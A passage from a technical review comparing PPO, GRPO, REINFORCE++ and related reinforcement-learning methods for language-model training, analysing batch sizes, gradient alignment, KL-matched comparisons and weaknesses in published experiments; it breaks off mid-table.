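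Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, also found that square-root scaling of the learning rate worked best. With 8,192 responses per update, a constant rate was slower, and raising the rate in proportion to the batch made training unstable. Both studies used Adam and checkable answers. The square-root rule is a sensible first guess for preference training too, but the largest useful batch depends on gradient noise and may be different.

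### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of PPO and GRPO across batch sizes, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same rule for limiting updates, so they differed mainly in how they estimated advantages. The rule dropped a token's gradient if its importance ratio fell outside 0.5 to 5, a much wider range than PPO usually uses for clipping.

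The mathematics runs trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 800 updates with three seeds. The terminal runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 updates with one seed, on tasks with up to 64 turns. PPO sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO sampled up to 16 and divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation.

PPO used the length-adaptive $\lambda$ described earlier, in which a larger $\alpha$ means less reliance on the critic's later predictions. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks:

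| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
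| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO did better than GRPO with small batches. With large batches, GRPO matched the two versions of PPO that relied less on the critic and beat the one that relied on it most. GRPO needed a larger batch to catch up with PPO on the terminal tasks than on mathematics. The terminal tasks are longer, but they also differ in the model, the data and the critic's inputs, so length may not fully explain the larger batch.

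PPO's advantage with small batches could save a lot of compute. In the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 responses per update scored 33.8, slightly above GRPO's 32.9 with 512. PPO took an estimated 91 GPU-hours and GRPO 342. PPO's figure leaves out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and 16,000 responses and which all the terminal PPO runs shared. A developer who trained only one model would pay the full cost:

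| | PPO, 128 responses per update | GRPO, 512 responses per update |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours without critic pretraining | 91 | 342 |
| GPU-hours with critic pretraining | About 141 | 342 |
| Responses without critic pretraining | 25,600 | 102,400 |
| Responses with critic pretraining | 41,600 | 102,400 |

PPO still uses less than half as much compute. At 2,048 responses per update, where the methods scored about the same, GRPO used 18–29% less compute than the two versions of PPO. Part of that saving may not carry over to preference training, because Wei and colleagues assumed that GRPO skips the training computation for groups with identical rewards, and a reward model seldom produces such groups.

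### The direction of the gradient

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover by how closely each method's gradient matches the true gradient in direction. They consider only direction because Adam largely cancels the gradient's size.

Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\mu$ the average of a method's estimates over many samples. The *alignment* $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $\mu$, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when bias changes the direction of $\mu$. The *noise scale* $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from a single response, divided by the squared length of $\mu$.

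In a batch of $B$ responses, the part of the estimate that points along $g$ averages $c\lVert\mu\rVert$. The noise makes the whole estimate longer, with a typical length of $\lVert\mu\rVert\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the approximate expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch reduces the noise term $\nu/B$ but cannot lift the cosine above $c$. A critic typically lowers $\nu$. If the policy's advantages also depend on the critic's later predictions, errors in those predictions lower $c$ as well. PPO can then lead with small batches and GRPO with large ones. Setting the two cosines equal and solving for $B$ gives the crossover:

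$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k - 1}, \qquad k = \left(\frac{c_{\text{GRPO}}}{c_{\text{PPO}}}\right)^2.$$

Take invented values of $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 200$ for PPO, and $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$ for GRPO. Then $k = 1/0.64 = 1.5625$, and the crossover is at

$$B^* = \frac{1{,}000 - 1.5625 \times 200}{1.5625 - 1} = \frac{687.5}{0.5625} \approx 1{,}220 \text{ responses.}$$

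| Responses per update | PPO's expected cosine | GRPO's expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

If PPO relied less on the critic's later predictions, both its alignment and its noise would rise. With $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 400$, the crossover would move to about 5,150 responses. The training results show the same pattern, with GRPO overtaking only the version of PPO that relied most on its critic.

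Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot (HalfCheetah). They estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts and then predicted the cosine at smaller batch sizes. The typical error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for attempts of 5 actions to 4,032 for attempts of 200, which helps explain why GRPO needs larger batches on longer tasks. PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO in HalfCheetah but a lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 measurements, so a critic doesn't always reduce the noise.

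### What the comparison leaves open

In the language-model experiments, the critics were given information that is usually unavailable in preference training. They had a reference solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. Withholding the reference solution in mathematics changed the benchmark average by no more than 0.3 points. Wei and colleagues report no such check for the terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest. Those results also come from one training seed per setting, and their error bars reflect only repeated evaluations of the same model.

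Runs with larger batches also used more responses in total. Every mathematics run had 800 updates, so a run with 4 responses per update used 3,200 responses and a run with 4,096 used 3.3 million. The learning rate stayed at $10^{-6}$ throughout. Given Li and colleagues' findings on retuning, the large-batch runs of both methods might have learned more from each response at a higher learning rate, which could change where GRPO catches up.

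There was also no reward model, no KL penalty and no REINFORCE++. Nobody has tested the formula on REINFORCE++, but it suggests that the variant with baseline should behave much like GRPO. The plain variant should have an alignment close to 1 but more noise, because differences between prompts add to the noise. If its noise scale were three times GRPO's in the example above, it would need about 4,800 responses per update to catch up with PPO, instead of 1,220.

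### Dividing a budget between prompts and responses

For a method that samples several responses per prompt, the total number of responses is

$$C = P \times G \times M,$$

where $P$ is the number of prompts per update, $G$ the number of responses per prompt and $M$ the number of updates. A budget of about one million responses could pay for 4,096 updates with 32 prompts and 8 responses each, or for 64 updates with 32 prompts and 512 responses each.

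Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study the choice of $G$, the number of responses sampled per prompt, mainly by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with GRPO. They used easy problems, which the model already solved 30–60% of the time, and hard ones, which it solved at most 6% of the time. On both sets, the best $G$ rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. With small groups, the model improved quickly at first but stopped improving sooner. On the easy set, 512 responses per prompt worked best at the largest budgets, and 2,048 gave no further gain. The best $G$ was lower on the hard set.

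The number of prompts per update mattered less than $G$. On the easy set, varying the number of prompts changed the score by 1.9%, while varying $G$ changed it by 9.2%. On the hard set, the changes were 2.2% for prompts and 3.1% for $G$. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest choosing $G$ to suit the budget, taking the smallest number of prompts that keeps training stable, and using the rest of the budget for more updates.

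More accurate baselines don't explain the benefit of large groups. Cheng and colleagues sampled 256 responses per prompt, calculated the advantages from all of them and trained on a random 64. This did about as well as sampling only 64, while training on all 256 did better. The researchers think large groups help by exploring more widely and by reducing interference, in which learning from some prompts undoes progress on others. With larger groups, progress was more even across the problems. On the hard set, PPO also did better with more responses per prompt, although it doesn't need a group for its baseline.

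Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that 128 prompts with 8 responses each worked about as well as 64 prompts with 16, and concluded that only the total number of responses per update mattered. But they tested a narrow range and counted only responses from groups that contained both correct and incorrect ones. Larger groups are less likely to be all correct or all incorrect, a benefit that shows up only when every response is counted, as Cheng and colleagues did.

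Ties are rare in preference training, so avoiding them helps little. Wider exploration could still help, but Cheng and colleagues tested only rewards of 0 and 1, so the group sizes that worked best for them are not a guide for training with reward-model scores.

Following the advice to choose $G$ in short runs could lead to a group size that is too small for a long run. Cheng and colleagues found that the best $G$ rises with the budget, whereas under Zhou and colleagues' rule, described earlier, it doesn't depend on the budget. The risk is lower in preference training if reward over-optimisation forces the developer to stop early, since the trial and the final run are then closer in length.

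## Judging comparisons made with preference rewards

Few published experiments compare PPO, GRPO or REINFORCE++ under a reward model trained on human preferences, and most of these vary more than the algorithm. The methods may also differ in how many responses they generate, how far they move from the reference model or how much tuning they receive, and any of these differences can determine which method looks best.

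### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both runs must start from the same model and use the same reward model, because reward models differ in scale and in the errors they make. Most papers meet this condition. Others are harder to meet:

| What to hold fixed | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Total responses, including those for baselines and critic pretraining | A method with four responses per prompt gets four times as many in one pass over the prompts |
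| KL divergence from the reference model | The policy that moved furthest gets the highest reward |
| Tuning effort | A carefully tuned new method beats a neglected baseline |
| Number of seeds, with at least three per method | One lucky run decides the ranking |
| A judge other than the training reward model | A policy that exploits the reward model looks best |

Equal tuning effort means giving each method the same number of trial runs to find its own settings. Using identical settings for every method instead can be unfair, because a learning rate that suits GRPO may not suit PPO, and PPO also requires choosing a critic learning rate and $\lambda$.

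The judge is usually another language model that picks the better of two answers. If a method wins a share $p$ of $N$ such comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which is about 2.2 percentage points for 500 prompts and 1.6 for 1,000. The difference between two methods' win rates has a larger standard error, up to about 3.2 points for 500 prompts, though using the same prompts for both methods usually reduces it. These figures exclude variation between training runs, so a two-point gap between single runs could easily be chance.

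### Reward at equal KL divergence

A policy can nearly always get more reward by moving further from the reference model, at least for a while. Comparing rewards after the same number of updates therefore doesn't separate how much reward a method gains for a given KL divergence from how quickly it moves away from the reference model.

Prompt B from the running example shows the relationship. Its four responses have rewards of −1, 1, 0 and 0. Suppose that the reference model gives each a probability of one quarter. The best policy for a given $\beta$ multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them to sum to 1. Each value of $\beta$ then gives the highest average reward that any policy can reach at that divergence:

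| | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 1.21 |
| Average reward | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Suppose two methods follow this curve, and after 100 updates one has reached a divergence of 0.22 and the other 0.66. The faster method's reward is 65% higher, but the slower one would earn the same reward if it trained until it reached the same divergence. A third method with a reward of 0.60 at a divergence of 0.66 also beats the slower method after 100 updates, but it earns less than the 0.76 that the curve gives at that divergence.

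For small divergences the curve has a simple form. With a large $\beta$, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the reference model, the average reward rises by about $\sigma^2/\beta$ and the divergence is about $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

$$\text{largest gain in reward} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}.$$

Quadrupling the divergence therefore at most doubles the gain in reward. A method with slightly more reward and far more divergence than another may just be further along the same curve of reward against divergence.

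To compare methods at equal KL divergence, a developer can save checkpoints throughout each run and sample new responses from them to the same held-out prompts. Plotting reward against divergence then shows which method has the higher reward at each level of divergence. The comparison requires the same KL estimator and unit for every checkpoint. An average divergence of 0.02 per token adds up to 5 over a 250-token response, so a figure is hard to interpret without its unit. Longer responses also tend to have a larger total.

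Two policies with the same divergence and reward can still differ in quality, because one may have reached that reward by exploiting the reward model. Plotting both the reward and the outside judge's score against divergence reveals this. A developer who only wants the best final model can skip matching divergence and use that judge to compare each method's best checkpoint. Matching divergence matters when the evidence is the training reward, or when the claim is that a method resists reward over-optimisation.

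### How critic-free training became credible

ChatGPT was widely known to use a variant of PPO, and many early efforts at preference training built on it, according to Lambert. The experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues in 2024 were among those that made simpler methods credible. Besides PPO and RLOO, whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, they tested two methods that used one response per prompt:

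- *Vanilla policy gradient* keeps PPO's critic as a baseline for each token but sets $\lambda$ to 1 and drops the importance ratio and clipping.
- *REINFORCE with a moving average* has no critic. It treats the whole response as one action and subtracts the average of all rewards seen so far in training.

They trained Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and both Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 then compared the models' outputs with reference answers from the datasets. The win rates in per cent were:

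| Method | Responses per prompt | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Tokens per answer (HH, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE with a moving average | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points while keeping one fewer network in memory. These gaps are too large to be noise from the judge. They established that preference training can work well without a critic, which it must for either GRPO or REINFORCE++ to be a plausible replacement for PPO.

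The experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues are weaker evidence about sample cost. For the same number of prompts, RLOO with four responses generates four times as many responses as PPO. They plotted reward against the number of responses only for RLOO and RAFT, a method that fine-tunes the model on the best response in each group. Their robustness tests, which raised $\beta$ or added noise to the rewards, also compared only RLOO and RAFT, so the experiments don't show that RLOO is more stable than PPO in the sense of varying less across seeds and settings.

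They also did not match the methods by KL divergence. They evaluated the checkpoint that the training reward model scored highest on test prompts, and they say they did not study over-optimisation of that model. They reported perplexity on the answers that people had preferred, which is higher when a model assigns those answers lower probability. For the Llama models, it was about 40 with PPO and 39 with vanilla policy gradient, compared with 27 to 29 for REINFORCE and RLOO. The two methods with critics may therefore have moved further from good text while gaining less reward, which slower training would not explain. But perplexity on human-preferred answers is only a rough substitute for KL divergence, which depends on the policy's own responses.

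Answer length also makes the win rates harder to interpret. Among the five Llama models in the table, those with longer answers always had higher win rates. Language-model judges often favour longer answers, so part of RLOO's lead may reflect length. The bias has limits, however. DPO, which trains on preference pairs without reinforcement learning, produced answers of 104 tokens and had a win rate of 61.9%, slightly below RLOO's.

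ReMax (2023) was another early critic-free method for preference training. It samples one response and generates a second, *greedy* response by choosing the most probable token at every step. Hu and colleagues give the advantage as the sampled response's reward minus the greedy response's. The greedy reward is a valid baseline because it doesn't depend on which response the policy sampled.

A single greedy response can be an unrepresentative baseline, though. If the greedy response to prompt B scores 0, the four sampled responses get advantages of −1, 1, 0 and 0. If it scores 1, the advantages are −2, 0, −1 and −1, and the best response gets no reinforcement. The expected gradient is the same in both cases, but the estimate is noisier in the second. The greedy response takes less compute than a second training response because it needs no gradient computation.

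### How much of PPO's deficit was tuning

Defenders of PPO can argue that its weak results often come from poor settings. Ahmadian and colleagues themselves say that tuning PPO well takes specialist knowledge. In their HH experiments, the Llama model trained with PPO gave answers averaging only 16.5 tokens, which suggests that the run went wrong. Starting the critic from a reward model can cause similar shortening early in training, as described earlier, but the results don't establish that this was the cause here.

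Their own table supports part of the reply. Going from PPO to RLOO in three steps separates the changes, shown here as gains in win rate in percentage points:

| Change | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO to vanilla policy gradient | 2.8 | 7.2 | 20.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient to REINFORCE with a moving average | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| REINFORCE to RLOO with four responses | 7.2 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
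| Total | 10.3 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

The change from PPO to vanilla policy gradient keeps the critic and accounts for almost two thirds of RLOO's lead over PPO with the Llama model, but only about a quarter on TL;DR. Most of this gain probably comes from setting $\lambda$ to 1, which a PPO user can do by changing one line of code. In separate tests, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that removing it made no meaningful difference.

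Dropping the critic added at most 3 points when both methods used one response per prompt. With about 1,000 test prompts, the smaller gains are within the noise. The remaining 6 to 9 points came from sampling four responses per prompt, which gives a better baseline and more training data. PPO can use several responses too, so comparing all methods at four responses per prompt would have been more informative about the critic.

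The reply is only a partial defense of PPO. Even at $\lambda = 1$, the critic did no better than a moving average, although it used more memory and computation. Difficulty of tuning also matters to a developer who has time for only a few trial runs. PPO's sensitivity should count against it when all methods get the same small tuning budget, while a comparison with a large budget shows what each method can achieve at its best. Researchers seldom state which of these they are measuring, and readers can tell only if the paper lists the settings tried for every method.

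Later results also weaken the general case against critics. In the large comparison by Wei and colleagues, described earlier, PPO beat GRPO with small batches, but the tasks had checkable answers and the critics received extra information.

### GRPO and REINFORCE++ in chat

In the main preference experiment on REINFORCE++, a chat experiment, Hu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already fine-tuned to follow instructions and trained it on 20,000 varied prompts. The reward model had been trained on about 700,000 human comparisons. They tested the trained model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests on which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model.

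| Method | Responses per prompt | Arena-Hard score | Average length in tokens | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ (plain) | 1 | 46.7 | 832 | 0.0561 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 | 0.0544 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 | 0.0515 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 greedy | 45.1 | 805 | 0.0560 |

Hu and colleagues call REINFORCE++ and GRPO statistically tied, but they report neither a statistical test nor the number of seeds. The standard Arena-Hard set has 500 prompts, so the full range of scores, from 44.6 to 46.8, is about one standard error and doesn't establish a ranking among the four methods. Hu and colleagues also give no score for the model before training, so it is unclear how much any of the algorithms improved it.

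What the tie implies about sample cost depends on how long each method trained. The paper gives neither the total number of responses nor the number of passes over the prompts, so readers cannot assume that the totals matched. Two plausible designs would have given very different comparisons:

| Held equal | REINFORCE++ | ReMax | GRPO and RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the 20,000 prompts | 20,000 responses | 40,000 responses | 80,000 responses |
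| 80,000 generated responses | 4 passes | 2 passes | 1 pass |

In the first design, REINFORCE++ would have matched GRPO with a quarter of the responses. In the second, the tie would show only that four passes with one response per prompt work about as well as one pass with four. Hu and colleagues conclude that sampling several responses per prompt is unnecessary for general chat and may even be suboptimal. The tie is consistent with it being unnecessary. The claim that it may be suboptimal rests on RLOO's lower score, but GRPO, which also used groups of four, scored highest.

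The experiment is also a poor test of batch normalisation, the idea behind REINFORCE++, because the plain variant differs from GRPO in its baseline, its standard deviation, the placement of its KL penalty and the number of responses per prompt. RLOO is closer to GRPO, as it uses the same group comparison without dividing by the group's standard deviation. If that division did serious harm, RLOO should have scored higher than GRPO, but it scored 2.2 points lower. A fairer test would have included REINFORCE++ with baseline at four responses per prompt, which Hu and colleagues left out. They also left out PPO, so the results don't show whether REINFORCE++ can match it in preference training.

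They also describe REINFORCE++ as more token-efficient because it had the highest score per token, 0.0001 above ReMax. This measure counts tokens in the finished model's answers, not the resources used in training. It is also an odd measure of quality, since a model that scored 30 with 400-token answers would get 0.075 per token, well above all four methods, although few users would prefer it.

### Does faster KL growth mean reward hacking?

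In the training curves from the same experiment, GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose quickly. The reward of REINFORCE++ rose more steadily, and its divergence stayed much smaller. Hu and colleagues infer that GRPO was exploiting the reward model, and that REINFORCE++ gains more reward per unit of divergence.

Reward and divergence would also both grow faster under GRPO if it were simply moving faster along the same reward-divergence curve. Supporting the efficiency claim requires plotting reward against divergence, but the paper plots each over the course of training. The same $\beta$ can also restrain GRPO less than REINFORCE++, because the two methods normally apply the KL penalty in different places, and the paper doesn't report the $\beta$ used for this experiment.

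There is also no direct evidence that GRPO's answers got worse. The only outside measure of quality here is the final Arena-Hard score, and GRPO did as well as REINFORCE++ on it. Hu and colleagues connect hacking with longer answers, but GRPO's answers were only 3% longer than REINFORCE++'s. Their explanation is still possible, because GRPO's division does amplify small errors in the reward model. Checking it would require Arena-Hard scores from several checkpoints of each run, to see whether GRPO's quality peaked and then fell as its reward kept rising.

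The evidence better supports the narrower claim that REINFORCE++ reached about the same judged quality while staying closer to the reference model. That could matter to a developer who wants to preserve the starting model's other abilities. But GRPO might have achieved the same result with a stronger penalty.

### PPO and GRPO on helpfulness data

PPO and GRPO meet directly under a preference reward in an experiment by Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*. Their own method, RGPO, replaces the importance ratio with a smooth function between 0 and 1 that limits the influence of samples on which the policy has changed a lot. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, using a small public reward model. Each method ran for 400 iterations with three seeds, and the figures below are averages over the last 100:

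| Method | KL penalty | Reward | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.211 ± 0.046 | 0.434 ± 0.054 |
| GRPO | None | 0.236 ± 0.023 | 0.778 ± 0.153 |
| RGPO | $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.243 ± 0.056 | 0.364 ± 0.019 |

GRPO's divergence is 1.8 times PPO's and 2.1 times RGPO's. (In one passage Sun and colleagues give 2.1 as the ratio to PPO, which their own figures contradict.)

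PPO and GRPO differ in reward by 0.025. If the ranges are standard deviations across seeds, the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{(0.046^2 + 0.023^2)/3} \approx 0.030$, so the experiment doesn't show which method earned the higher reward. RGPO's reward is 0.032 higher than PPO's, but with a standard error of 0.042, that difference is also inconclusive. The difference in divergence between PPO and GRPO is stronger evidence, at nearly four standard errors.

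That gap most likely arose because the experiment penalized PPO, but not GRPO, for moving away from the reference model. The original GRPO includes a KL penalty, which would probably have lowered its divergence here. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using a KL penalty in preference training than for choosing PPO's critic over GRPO's group average.

At equal divergence, the comparison might shift in favor of either method. If both followed the same square-root curve, 1.8 times the divergence would give roughly a third more improvement in reward. Checking whether GRPO gained more or less than that would require the reward before training, which isn't in the table of results. GRPO's measured divergence was also already about 0.25 at the first iteration, when a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model should have a divergence near zero. Some of the reported divergence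 may therefore come from how it was estimated or smoothed.

Sun and colleagues call the steady growth of GRPO's divergence a textbook sign of reward over-optimisation. As in the chat experiment, they infer falling quality from growing divergence. But no outside judge scored the answers in this experiment, so the results can't show whether over-optimisation occurred.

The experiment does better on two other criteria. All the methods sampled four responses per prompt with the same batch size, which should have kept the number of responses equal, and each method had three seeds. Across seeds, PPO's rewards varied twice as much as GRPO's, but GRPO's divergence varied almost three times as much as PPO's, so neither was clearly more stable. Three runs per method are too few to measure such differences reliably.

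The runs were also very short. With a batch size of four and four responses per prompt, 400 iterations use at most 6,400 responses, a small fraction of what the chat experiment used. A method that learns quickly from a few thousand responses may not be ahead after a hundred thousand, and PPO's critic has little time to become accurate in a run this short. The methods also shared a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and other settings, which satisfies the condition of identical settings but not equal tuning.

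### The missing three-way comparison

No comparison published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ together under a reward model trained on human preferences. In their preference runs, Qi and colleagues compare GRPO only with their own method. Logic-RL, a project on logic puzzles, did compare all three, but with verifiable rewards. PPO at $\lambda = 1$ came first there and GRPO last, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

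The two preference experiments don't establish that REINFORCE++ performs about as well as PPO, even though REINFORCE++ tied with GRPO in one and GRPO roughly tied with PPO in the other. The GRPO runs used different models, reward models and prompts, and one had no KL penalty. Each tie also reflects large uncertainty as much as similar performance, and combining the results adds to that uncertainty.

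A developer could fill the gap for a particular model with a moderate number of runs. A useful test would have four arms: PPO at $\lambda = 1$, GRPO, and both variants of REINFORCE++. If each arm got eight tuning runs of 10,000 responses and five final runs of 50,000 with different seeds, the whole test would take

$$4 \times (8 \times 10{,}000 + 5 \times 50{,}000) = 1.32 \text{ million responses.}$$

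Responses used to pretrain PPO's critic should count toward PPO's response budget. Each training run should save checkpoints at regular intervals, and an outside judge should compare each checkpoint's answers with the starting model's. Plotting the judge's scores against KL divergence and, separately, against total responses would show which method improves most for a given divergence and which needs the fewest responses to reach a given score.

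A smaller test could give GRPO and REINFORCE++ with baseline the same group size, KL penalty and loss averaging. The only difference would be that GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation and REINFORCE++ with baseline divides by the batch's, so any reliable difference in results would come from the normalisation. None of the published preference experiments has isolated this effect.

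## Judging comparisons made with verifiable rewards and tool use

Experiments with checkable answers are more common than preference experiments. Several compare GRPO or PPO with some form of REINFORCE, but their rankings conflict. REINFORCE++ came first in its creators' own tool-use experiment, while another team found that GRPO scored up to 47 points higher.

Neither ranking applies directly to preference training, because the rewards differ. A program that checks answers leaves the policy little to exploit, so these experiments can't show which method leads a policy to exploit a reward model's errors sooner. With verifiable rewards, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation mostly reweights questions, whereas with a reward model it can enlarge the model's errors.

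Responses in these comparisons are longer than in most preference training. An agent may act for 20 turns and receive a single reward at the end, which makes it hard to determine which steps helped, whatever the method. Evidence about noise and faulty code applies better to preference training, since both can ruin a run whether the reward is verifiable or based on preferences.

### Thirty training questions

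Hu and colleagues tested overfitting by training on only 30 questions, all from the 2024 AIME, and evaluating on the 2025 AIME. They used the plain variant of REINFORCE++ but sampled several responses per prompt. It still subtracts the batch mean, so it differs from GRPO in both its baseline and its standard deviation. The scores in per cent were:

| | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions, one attempt | 95.0 | 71.0 |
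| New questions, one attempt | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| New questions, at least one success in 16 attempts | 0.4 | 40.0 |

The model trained with GRPO could answer the training questions within a few steps but did not improve on new ones. Hu and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting and credit batch normalisation with preventing it in REINFORCE++.

However, the two policies had learned their training questions to different degrees. A checkpoint saved when GRPO reached 71% on those questions might also have kept some ability on new ones. The scores before training are also missing, so the 2.5% doesn't show whether REINFORCE++ improved, preserved or reduced the model's ability on new questions.

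The last row of the table also needs checking. The 2025 AIME has 30 questions, so 16 attempts at each make 480. An accuracy of 2.5% means 12 correct attempts, and 40% of the questions is also 12. If both figures come from the same attempts, REINFORCE++ solved 12 questions exactly once each. Even if all the questions were equally hard, 12 correct attempts would fall on 12 different questions only about 9% of the time.

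GRPO's 0.4% is odd as well, because one solved question out of 30 would already count as 3.3%. Averaging over many more attempts could produce 0.4%, but so could a unit error, since 0.4 as a fraction is 40%, the same score as REINFORCE++. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the gap.

GRPO could still plausibly memorise answers faster, because dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards gives extra weight to rarely solved questions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy can guess one by luck. The update then strongly reinforces that answer, and with 30 questions the policy can memorise them all. Memorising individual prompts is a smaller danger in preference runs, which use thousands of them.

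### Logic puzzles and a larger mathematics set

Hu and colleagues also trained models on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the solver must work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. A random guess is right one time in four with two people and one time in 256 with eight. GRPO was competitive on puzzles with two or three people, but REINFORCE++ did better at every size from four up. The average scores were 55.7 for GRPO and 62.1 for REINFORCE++. GRPO's performance collapsed on the hardest puzzles, which had eight people, a size the models had not trained on.

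Logic-RL, the logic-puzzle project mentioned earlier, also ranked GRPO last. The two projects together are better evidence than either alone, though both concern one narrow kind of puzzle.

The differences were much smaller when the team trained a Qwen2.5-Math base model on the MATH dataset:

| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| AMC 2023 | 59.22 | 60.47 |
| MATH-500 | 73.00 | 72.00 |

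Hu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that REINFORCE++ generalises better, because it led on the two competitions and trailed only on the test that resembles the training data, but the table is compatible with no difference between the methods. The AIME lead of 2.08 points is about 0.6 of a question. On MATH-500, one point is five problems, and each score has a standard error of about two points.

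### Tool use

In the tool-use experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model learned to solve competition problems by writing and running Python code. Here the team used REINFORCE++ with baseline, so it shared GRPO's group mean. Each score averages 32 attempts per question:

| Benchmark | PPO | GRPO | REINFORCE++ with baseline | Lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.20 | 31.66 | 30.83 | −0.83 |
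| AIME 2025 | 21.66 | 21.87 | 27.18 | 5.31 |
| HMMT 2025 | 15.00 | 16.97 | 17.91 | 0.94 |
| HMMT 2024 | 18.43 | 17.70 | 18.95 | 1.25 |
| CMIMC | 23.95 | 24.68 | 25.62 | 0.94 |
| Average | 21.85 | 22.58 | 24.10 | 1.52 |

AIME 2025 accounts for 70% of REINFORCE++'s lead over GRPO. Without it, REINFORCE++ averages 23.33 and GRPO 22.75, a gap of 0.58 points. PPO's average barely changes, at 21.90, and REINFORCE++'s lead over it shrinks from 2.25 points to 1.43.

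The 5.3-point gap on AIME 2025 is probably not due to chance in sampling answers, because with 960 attempts per model the standard error of the difference is at most about two points. The model trained with REINFORCE++ did better by the equivalent of 1.6 of the 30 questions. Hu and colleagues report neither seeds nor error bars, so it is unclear whether another training run with the same algorithm would also do better. All five benchmarks test the same three trained models, so REINFORCE++'s lead over PPO on all five is closer to one independent result than to five.

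The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of batch normalisation, because REINFORCE++ with baseline used the $k_2$ estimator for its KL penalty, where GRPO normally uses $k_3$. Hu and colleagues credit the two changes together. For training settings they refer to ZeroTIR, an earlier project whose listed authors include two of their team. This makes it harder to judge whether PPO, which has the most settings to tune, was tuned as carefully as the new method.

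### AgentGym-RL finds the opposite

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, present software for training agents that act over many turns. It supports PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++, and they compared GRPO with REINFORCE++ on three kinds of task. TextCraft is a text game about crafting items from ingredients, BabyAI asks the agent to follow instructions in a grid of rooms, and the search tasks require looking up facts to answer questions. The models were Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The untrained scores below come from the project's main results:

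| Model and method | TextCraft | BabyAI | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 14.00 | 52.22 | 13.50 |
| 3B with REINFORCE++ | 28.00 | 70.00 | 13.25 |
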